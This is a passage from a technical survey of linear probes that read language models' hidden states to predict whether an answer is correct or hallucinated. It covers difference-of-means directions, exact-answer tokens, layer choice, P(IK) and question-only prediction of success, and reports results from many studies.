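The fall to 0.499 follows from algebra, so it does not prove that the whole signal lies along one direction. Removing $\delta$ from every hidden state gives the two classes the same mean. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from hidden states, proves that no linear classifier can then have a lower expected loss than one that gives every answer the same score. This is because, for a convex loss such as the logistic one, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is never below its loss at the class mean, and here the two means are identical. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that the best-fitting logistic probe then has an AUROC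 of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it.

Any property that a linear probe can detect would vanish in the same way. In the two-number example, removing $\delta$ leaves only $h_2$, which has an AUROC of 0.5, even though $h_2$ raised the score from 0.81 to 1.

The 0.834 for $\delta$ alone is better evidence, since the algebra doesn't guarantee it. Correcting $\delta$ for correlated entries, as LDA does, closes 73% of the gap between $\delta$ and regularised logistic regression. The correction mattered even more in Sadeghi and Becker's tests on truthfulness and sentiment. Across three models, it raised the AUROC of the difference of means from 0.60–0.89 to 0.96–0.98.

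The study also compares logistic regression with twelve more elaborate designs. Eleven can be tested on the dataset they were trained on, and they score between 0.680 and 0.890. The twelfth only aligns one dataset with another. The comparison is a weak test of logistic regression, because the researchers built the twelve designs to test ideas about geometry, and several discard most of the hidden state. One keeps only 12 numbers that describe how the vector's length changes from layer to layer, and it still reaches 0.773. Published detectors designed for a model's own answers also did poorly, but the study tested them on prepared answers.

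The 0.952 comes from the best layer for each model and dataset, picked after the fact. LayerMix, the study's own method, avoids that choice. It scores every layer by cross-validation within the training data, keeps the best five, trains a logistic regression on each and averages their probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\ell \in \text{best five}} \sigma(w_\ell^\top h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

LayerMix reaches 0.954, compared with 0.941 for a single probe at the middle layer. Scoring all the layers and training the five probes takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples. LayerMix beats the best single layer by only 0.002, so it is mainly useful when the best layer isn't known in advance.

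### What the paired design leaves out

All these figures come from a model reading answers that someone else wrote. The study includes one small test of whether the direction carries over to answers the model writes itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 817 TruthfulQA questions, getting 447 right and 370 wrong. A probe on prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the difference-of-means direction from those answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on the model's own. The direction computed from the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the one from prepared answers, with a cosine of −0.095.

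Pairing may explain part of this. When each question comes with both a true and a false answer, features of the question largely cancel out of $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. When a model writes its own answers, its answers to hard questions are mostly wrong, so the difference of means also reflects difficulty. The test shows only that this direction is the wrong one for the model's own answers, and a linear probe trained on those answers might still work.

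### Linear and nonlinear probes

Aiersilan compared a linear probe with a small neural network on three models compressed to 4 bits per weight, using four sets of prepared answers. The two probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 across the twelve combinations of model and answer set. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, where the network scored 0.925 and the linear probe 0.915. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found differences of at most 0.002 in its nine combinations, on much larger datasets.

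Aiersilan's comparison could not have detected a small advantage, because scores on the 80 test answers varied by up to 0.025 between training runs and both probes were close to a perfect score on HaluEval. On simple statements about capitals and chemical symbols, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but the network classified 97.5% to 99.2% of answers correctly and the linear probe 91.3% to 96.3%. The linear probe ranked the answers almost perfectly, but was less accurate because the standard cut-off of 0.5 was in the wrong place for its scores.

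Both studies used prepared answers, so the result may not hold in other settings. The mean-shift paper cites work by Liang and Wang in which nonlinear probes did better than linear ones at finding errors token by token in free text.

A more flexible probe can memorise more of its training data, which also makes a good score harder to interpret. Belinkov describes a control in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score from the score with real labels. In tests on properties of words, this difference tended to be larger for linear probes than for nonlinear ones. Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check on SAPLMA, whose accuracy on the training data was 86.4% with real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones.

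### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information to generate its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example of a model that always picks the same option, although a probe could read the correct one from its last hidden state every time. The correct choice $Z$ is 0 or 1, and the last hidden state equals $Z$. The model scores option 0 at 0 and option 1 at $Z - 2$, which is −2 or −1, so it always picks option 0.

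To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state along it and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B to label translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true or false, and added a probe's direction to the hidden states of false ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, even though the two probes classified the translations about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the directions scored 0.58 and 0.55.

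Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split in newer models. They adjusted the strength of each change so that all directions disturbed unrelated text equally. The best probe direction for truthfulness then shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. The reason may be the same as in the two-number example, where LDA gives $h_2$ a weight of −4 to cancel noise, although changing $h_2$ need not make an answer more or less true.

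A large effect does not show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from nonfactual text, by taking the difference between the mean hidden states for likely and unlikely endings. Adding this direction had an effect of 0.70 on false translations in the 13B model, but a probe using the same direction did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements.

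## Which layer and which token to read

A model with 32 layers that writes a 50-token response computes 1,600 hidden states, and a linear probe usually reads one of them. Earlier probes mostly read the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad and colleagues tested the tokens in between and found that choosing the right one could raise a probe's AUROC by nearly 0.2.

### Exact answer tokens

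A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue for several sentences. Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, whatever the model writes afterwards. In this example they are the tokens of "Hartford", since replacing it with "Bridgeport" would make the answer wrong. The word "iconic" is not included, because replacing it with "old" would leave the answer correct.

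A program can't apply that definition directly, so the researchers used a substitute. Where a task has a fixed list of possible answers, simple rules find the one the model gave. For open questions, the program searches the response for the reference answer. If the reference isn't there, usually because the model was wrong, a second language model (Mistral-7B-Instruct) is given the question and the response and copies out the short answer. The program checks that this answer appears word for word in the response, and drops the question after five failed attempts.

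Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "Hartford" into "Hart" and "ford". At the last token of the question, the hidden state can reflect how much the model has learned about the subject, but there is no answer yet. At "is", the model is about to name a city, and at "Hart" it has written only part of the name. The state at "ford" is the first that can combine the question with the complete answer, and the state at the comma can do the same through attention. By the end of the response, the model is describing other things about the city, so the last hidden state is less likely to contain information about whether "Hartford" was right.

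Orgad and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The ten datasets include trivia, film casts, common sense, arithmetic word problems (called Math) and the sentiment of film reviews. The models answered without a prescribed short format, and the researchers left out refusals. The probes were logistic regressions, and the researchers used validation data to choose the layer for each token position. The probes read the output of a layer's feed-forward part instead of the full hidden state, which made no significant difference in preliminary tests. The AUROC figures below are for the two instruction-tuned models.

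| Token the probe reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Token after the exact answer | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Second-to-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

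For Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe that reads the last token of the response does worse than one without access to the answer. For Llama on the same questions, reading at the exact answer instead of the last token raises the score by only 0.02. Response length may partly explain this difference, since a probe should lose less by reading the last token when fewer tokens follow the answer.

The exact answer is also not always the best position to read. With the base version of Mistral, the last token did slightly better than the exact answer on film casts (0.79 against 0.78). The end of the question did better on judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.88 against 0.84).

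Part of the benefit comes from knowing where the answer is. One method that needs no training takes the lowest raw score the model gave any token it wrote, and treats a low value as a sign that the answer may be wrong. When Orgad and colleagues applied it only to the exact answer tokens of Mistral-7B-Instruct, its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.71 on Math. For the base version on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability within the exact answer scored 0.85 and the probe 0.84. The hidden states helped much more on Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions. The raw scores of Mistral-7B-Instruct were close to chance there, at 0.53, while the probe reached 0.92.

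### Middle and late layers

Training a probe at every layer and token shows where the internal states best predict correctness, and the pattern was similar for nearly every model and dataset. The signal is strong right after the question, fades as the model writes its opening words, peaks at the exact answer, and partly recovers at the end of the response. Probes usually work best on the middle and later layers.

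A likely reason is that early layers still mostly describe the individual token. At "ford", the model needs several layers of attention to bring in "capital" and "Connecticut" and combine them with what its weights store about Hartford. The last layers have to produce the next token, here a comma, which depends little on whether Hartford is the right city. Orgad and colleagues observed the pattern but did not test this explanation.

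Other results fit this pattern only partly. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to find hallucinated passages in tasks where the model must stick to a supplied text, such as a document to summarise. On data from the task they were trained on, these probes reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4, perhaps because comparing a sentence with a document in the prompt takes less processing than recalling a fact. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) got good results from a layer 95% of the way up, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

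In the upper half of the model's layers, the choice of layer seems to matter less than the choice of token. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, a probe at the middle layer did nearly as well as one at the best layer, though the test used prepared answers.

The layers in the table above were chosen using validation data, so the choice of layer does not inflate those scores. But before Orgad and colleagues tested probes on a dataset the probes had not been trained on, they used that dataset's labels to pick the best token and layer. Their scores are therefore somewhat higher than a user should expect on a new task without labels, and a user who had labels could train a probe on them directly.

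### Just after the answer

Probes on the token after the exact answer predicted correctness about as well as probes on the answer's last token. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied the position after the answer in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model answered about 7,200 TriviaQA questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and stated its confidence in each answer. A new prompt then presented the question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and a request to say whether the answer was correct. The probe read the hidden state at the line break, which could not reflect the request because attention doesn't reach later tokens.

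This probe learned to predict whether the model would say yes or no when judging its own answer, not whether the answer was correct, so its AUROC can't be compared with those of correctness probes. At layer 30, roughly halfway up the model, it scored 0.986. A classifier given the answer's token probabilities, the stated confidence and even the true correctness of the answer scored 0.908 on the same task. But the model's verdict is a poor guide to correctness. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and also 68% of its wrong ones, so perfectly predicting its verdict would separate right answers from wrong with an AUROC of only (0.98 + 0.32)/2, or 0.65. The token probabilities alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.76.

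Kumaran and colleagues then asked the model for a second answer. The model changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the replacements were right. A probe at the line break, read before the model tried again, weakly predicted which replacements would be right (AUROC 0.614), while the model's stated confidence and token probabilities together did no better than chance.

They also tested whether the model uses these hidden states. They replaced the tokens of the answer with averages, after which the model's verdicts hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Then they put back the original hidden state at a single token and layer:

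- Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 brought back all of the model's ability to tell right from wrong.
- Restoring the line break at layer 30 brought back 74% of it.
- Restoring the last token of the prompt at layer 35 brought back all of it.
- Restoring the token after the line break brought back nothing at any layer, although a probe could read the verdict there too.

The information seems to move from the answer to later tokens over successive layers, so the best layer depends on which token the probe reads. When the researchers overwrote the line break's hidden state and left everything else intact, the verdicts stayed the same, so the line break is not the only route the information takes.

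A probe gains more from waiting for the answer on some tasks than on others. On medical exam questions, *HARISSA* reports an AUROC of 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. The gap is smaller on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, where the AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.92. Both results come from a model fine-tuned to predict its own errors. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC after the answer by 0.12 on the medical questions and 0.09 on BBH, but raised it by at most 0.04 before the answer. Without fine-tuning, the gain from waiting is roughly 0.08 to 0.12 on the medical questions and 0.02 to 0.06 on BBH. The medical range is close to the 0.09 gained for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA by probing at the exact answer instead of the end of the question.

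### Scattered and repeated mistakes

Even with a well-chosen layer and token, some mistakes are easier to detect than others. Orgad and colleagues had each model answer every question 30 times, with random sampling, and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct said Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave more than twenty names, and named the actual author, Frederick Forsyth, once.

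They then trained one probe for each pattern to distinguish that pattern from all the others. Each probe received only the hidden state from one answer, generated without random sampling. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models tested.

| Pattern over 30 samples | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 | 0.79–0.90 | 0.69–0.91 |
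| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 | 0.58–0.88 | 0.57–0.79 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 | – | 0.69–0.90 |

On trivia, a single hidden state shows quite clearly when the model would give different answers if asked repeatedly, but much less clearly when it would repeat one mistake. A model that wrongly answers Caerleon 29 times out of 30 may be in nearly the same state as one that repeats a correct answer, though the scores don't show which patterns the probe confuses. Agreement methods also miss repeated mistakes, so on trivia a probe is weakest on the errors where it would add the most to those methods.

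Repeated mistakes were easier to recognise on the other two datasets. On Winobias, this is because each question has only two possible answers. Most questions that a model doesn't usually get right are therefore ones it usually gets wrong in the same way, so a probe for repeated mistakes is nearly the reverse of a probe for questions the model usually gets right. That explanation doesn't apply to arithmetic, where three of the four models still scored at least 0.85 and the base version of Llama scored 0.69.

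### When there is no single answer

Before a probe can read the exact answer, the answer has to be located in each response. The model can usually do this itself: on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, each of the four models extracted its own short answer in 95% to 99% of cases. But this extra call to the model takes far more computation than the probe.

The experiments also began the search for each answer with the reference answer, which a user would not have. The program therefore located most right answers by matching a string and most wrong ones by prompting a language model. If the two methods cut the text at different places, say one after "Hartford" and the other after "Connecticut", the probe could learn to recognise which method was used. Orgad and colleagues dropped questions with failed extractions to prevent a related bias, but that would not remove this one.

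A biography or a page of medical advice contains dozens of answers, and averaging the hidden states over the whole text makes an error in any one of them hard to detect. For a linear probe, the score of the average is the average of the token scores (before the function $\sigma$), so an invented date that takes up one token in a hundred contributes only a hundredth of its score to the result.

Obeso and colleagues instead estimate, for every token, the probability that it belongs to a hallucinated entity, such as an invented name, date or citation. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities in long responses, search the web for each one, and label it hallucinated if the search failed to support it. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 80.6%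 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

An entity usually covers several tokens, and often only one is wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake may lie entirely in the final "02". Training every token of the phrase to score high would punish the probe for giving "born" a low score, which is reasonable. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

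BCE is the log loss of logistic regression, $p_i$ is the probability for token $i$, and $y_i$ is that token's label. The second sum runs over entities $s$ and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens belong to no entity. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token, and training then shifts toward the highest-scoring token in each entity.

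Suppose "born in 2002" is wrong, and a probe scores its four tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, where a higher score means more likely wrong. The log losses on the four tokens add up to 6.3, nearly all of it from the first three, while the loss on the highest score alone is 0.1. If the date were right, the loss on the highest score would be 2.3, so the probe must give every token of a true entity a low score.

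The AUROC figures below compare the linear probes with the best of three untrained methods: perplexity, semantic entropy, and the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. LongFact consists of prompts that call for detailed factual answers. HealthBench consists of medical questions, none of which were used to train the probes.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, best untrained | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.3-70B, best untrained | Llama-3.3-70B, probe |
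|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |

The probe's advantage is large on long text. On TriviaQA, an untrained method beats the probe for the smaller model, but Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five samples or wrong in all five. This makes their test easier than Orgad and colleagues' version, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

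The long-text scores may be slightly too high. They cover only the entities that Claude marked, so a false alarm on any other token doesn't lower them. Phrase length could also account for some of the AUROC. An entity's score is its highest token score, which gives longer phrases more chances to score high, and Claude tended to mark longer phrases when the error was in how real things were related. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be false even though the academy and the year both exist.

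Because the probe scores each token as the model writes it, a system can stop a response as soon as a score is too high. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with a stronger version of the detector, trained together with small additions to the model's weights. Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Stopping at high scores raised the share of completed answers that were correct, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also lost about half of the correct answers. On LongFact, the linear probe for the same model detects 65% of hallucinated entities when it wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones.

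## Predicting success from the question alone

A probe applied at the last token of the question can flag a likely error before the model starts to answer. Because there is no answer to judge yet, the probe can only estimate the model's success rate on the question, which is the share of its answers that would be right if it answered many times.

Suppose a model answers a question 30 times, with random sampling, and is right 20 times. All 30 answers follow the same question and therefore the same hidden state, so the probe has to give all of them the same probability $p$. Its total log loss is

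$$-20\log p - 10\log(1-p)$$

The loss is smallest where $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 2/3$. No predictor that uses only the question can do better, and this one still gives each of the ten wrong answers a score of 2/3. Its Brier score on the 30 answers is 0.22.

The limit comes from random sampling. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the question determines the answer and the success rate is either 0 or 1. A perfect prediction is then possible in principle, but the hidden state at the end of the question would have to reflect whether everything the model is about to write will lead to a correct answer.

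A model can have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. For example, a model asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks numbers in that range at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans. Success rate also differs from agreement between samples. Researchers have trained probes to predict agreement from the question too, using semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples vary in meaning.

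### P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues called the success rate P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. In 2022 they trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict it:

1. Put ten solved trivia questions in front of a TriviaQA question, so that the model copies the format of the answers.
2. Sample 30 answers at temperature 1, which means that the model picks each token with the probability it computed for that token.
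3. Mark each answer by comparing it with the reference.
4. Make 30 training examples from the question, one per answer, labelled "I know" for a right answer and "I don't know" for a wrong one.
5. Add a value head to the model. This is an extra output that turns the internal state at a token into one number.
6. Train the head and the whole model on these labels, applying the loss only at the last token of the question.
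7. For a new question, take the head's output at the last token.

A question that the model answered correctly in 20 of 30 attempts enters the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown, which has the same effect as one example with the label 2/3. These contradictory labels make training noisy, so the researchers used large batches of 7,680 examples.

The results below are for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right. One version of the predictor was trained only on trivia. The other was also trained on arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a set of passages that each have a missing word. Neither was trained on GSM8K.

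| Test set | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia predictor was even better at ranking arithmetic questions by their chance of being answered correctly than at ranking trivia questions. But its probabilities for arithmetic were poor, and training on arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA, the trivia predictor gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. On most new tasks, it underestimated how often the model would succeed. Training on more varied tasks helped even on GSM8K,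 which neither version of the predictor had been trained on.

The predictor also responded to relevant text added to the prompt, although it was trained only on bare questions. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" it gave a probability of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average probability on TriviaQA, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

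In a test with hints for GSM8K problems, P(IK) rose as the researchers showed more of a correct solution and fell when the hint belonged to a different problem, so the rise is probably not just an effect of extra text. Wrong solutions to the right problem got lower scores than correct ones, though they still partly misled the predictor. P(IK) therefore seems to depend on whether the model can produce the answer, from its weights or from the prompt.

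### A direction learned from trivia

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a frozen model's hidden states can be used to predict if it will answer a question correctly. They used six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding, and the researchers stored its hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it generated any of the answer. They then computed a direction as the difference between the mean hidden state for questions the model got right and the mean for those it got wrong.

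They used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer for each model, learned the direction from other trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five more question sets. Three of these cover facts about the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, and Olympic gold medallists. The fourth contains arithmetic questions, such as "What is 531 times 955?", and the fifth is GSM8K, which contains math word problems.

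The researchers compared the direction with two alternatives. One was the confidence the model stated when asked whether it could answer. The other was a logistic regression whose only input was a vector representing the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. It was trained on the same trivia questions and labels as the direction. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

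| Test set | Direction in hidden states | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Bare arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

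On trivia, the text classifier predicted success better than the direction did for five of the six models. A stronger text classifier, built from decision trees, did better for all six. Predicting success on familiar kinds of question therefore didn't require access to the model. However, the direction is a difference of means, which is a weak classifier, and a better probe might have matched the text classifiers.

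The order reverses on new facts. The direction beat the logistic text classifier in 17 of 18 comparisons on birth years, cities and medals, while the decision trees did worse than the logistic classifier in all 18. The text classifiers probably learned patterns peculiar to TriviaQA, while the direction probably captures something broader, such as how familiar the model is with the subject. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. High-scoring wrong answers were often near misses, such as 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. But questions about famous people are easy for most models, so the direction could instead reflect the subject's fame, which a reader could recognize from the question.

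Finding the direction takes few labeled examples. Training on 160 questions gave good results, and training on 2,560 worked as well as using the full training set of 48,540.

It was close to chance on GSM8K for every model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness in different ways. That explanation is too broad, because they also report an AUROC of at least 0.78 on bare arithmetic, so the failure is specific to word problems. Similarly, P(IK) trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.624 on GSM8K.

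The prompt may have made transfer weaker. It asked for only a number, without working, and the models got just 11% to 44% of the word problems right. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Kadavath and colleagues let their model write out its reasoning and still saw weak transfer. The hidden states do contain some information about these problems. With a cut-off fixed in advance, a direction learned from GSM8K classified about 66% of its questions correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction.

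Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The questions that drew this reply scored at the low end of the direction, below those that the model tried and got wrong. The researchers conclude that the direction also measures confidence. The training labels counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which partly explains the low scores but not why these questions scored below those with other wrong answers. The pattern doesn't show that the model uses this direction when it declines to answer.

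### Greedy answers, majority votes and longer reasoning

The direction that failed on GSM8K was learned from trivia questions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions directly on mathematics questions and got much better results. They measured success in two ways, by whether the model's single greedy answer was correct and by whether the most common of five sampled answers was correct.

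Two baselines used only the question. One counted its words, and the other, TF-IDF, weighted each word by how often it occurs in the question and how rare it is in other questions. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI that can reason at low, medium or high effort.

| Model and way of answering | Questions right | Probe | TF-IDF | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
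| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, majority | 76% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority | 83% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, greedy | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, majority | 58% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort, majority | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort, majority | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
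| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, majority | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

For the smallest mathematics model, success was easier to predict for greedy answers (0.84) than for majority votes (0.76). Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that this is because greedy decoding removes the noise of sampling. But the larger mathematics model showed no such difference, and for the general 1.5-billion-parameter model, success was far easier to predict for majority votes. For that model's greedy answers, counting words predicted success better than the probe did.

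The figures are also less precise than they look. Each AUROC in the table is an average over three test sets, and one of them, the AIME 2025 competition, has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average. At high effort, GPT-OSS got 28 of the 30 right, so the AIME part of its 0.64 average depends on how the probe ranked the other two against those 28.

The decline with more reasoning also appeared in a larger test, on 2,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), contests for school students. The researchers measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. It fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 and then 0.40 as effort increased.

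Part of this decline may come from the labels. Each problem's success rate is calculated from five samples, and as the model improves, it solves more problems in all five, so fewer problems can be ranked against each other. Longer reasoning also makes the outcome depend more on text the model has not yet written, which is a reason to probe again once reasoning has begun. A small neural network recovered some of the loss at high effort in the first test, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its correlation on the AMC problems was only 0.11.

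### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

A predictor could do well by judging how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different training data. They used only trivia questions that exactly one of the two models got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but only by 0.05 to 0.07.

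A problem's difficulty for humans is easier to predict from hidden states than its difficulty for language models. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard AMC problems are for students. The difficulty ratings came from item response theory, which infers a problem's difficulty from who solved it and who did not. The best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with these ratings. On GSM8K, where the ratings were based on language models' results, the best probe reached 0.58.

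In that comparison, the problems changed along with the ratings, so their effects can't be separated. The GSM8K ratings also measure how other language models performed, not the one under study. Lugoloobi and colleagues later avoided both issues by using probes to predict human difficulty and the model's own success rate on the same AMC problems. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

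Noisy labels can't explain why human difficulty was easier to predict than the Qwen models' own success, since those success rates came from 50 samples per problem. The wording of the problems explains some of the gap. TF-IDF alone scored 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, but only 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success. Hidden states beat TF-IDF by about 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success, so access to the model helps more with predicting its own success.

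The two kinds of difficulty also become less correlated as models improve. When GPT-OSS went from low to high reasoning effort, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. The model still wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, including many it could solve reliably, so the length of its reasoning is a poor predictor of failure.

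Lugoloobi and Russell saw a related change when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Probes for human difficulty held steady or improved, while probes for difficulty ratings based on language models lost up to half their performance in early and middle layers. They tracked the probes in only this model, so the pattern may not be general.

### Code before the model writes it

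*Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested question-only prediction on programming. Qwen3-4B made a first attempt at 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and unit tests determined whether each program was correct. A logistic regression predicted the result from the hidden state at the last prompt token.

Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, so a probe could succeed by detecting length. To control for this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state, predicting the entry from the number of prompt tokens $L$, and subtracted the fitted value:

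$$h'_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j L)$$

The lines came from the training tasks only. A new probe trained on the adjusted vectors had an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.955 for the full hidden state and 0.720 for prompt length alone.

A limit on program length may have made success easier to predict. Di Cicco stopped the model after 768 tokens, and 136 of its 382 failed first attempts hit that limit, often with repetitive, broken code. A probe could score well by predicting which attempts would run too long.

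Most of the signal remains after adjusting for prompt length. But Di Cicco adjusted only for prompt length, and a task's vocabulary can reveal much more about its difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five programs would pass on LiveCodeBench. For two Qwen coding models, a TF-IDF classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.86 and 0.84, not far below the probes' 0.91 and 0.90. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, TF-IDF scored 0.83, slightly above the probe's 0.81. A similar word-based classifier might account for much of Di Cicco's 0.940.

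### Choosing a model and choosing an answer

A question-only score is useful for decisions about the question, such as which model should answer it. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models or effort settings and sent each question to the option with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i - \lambda \hat c_i$$

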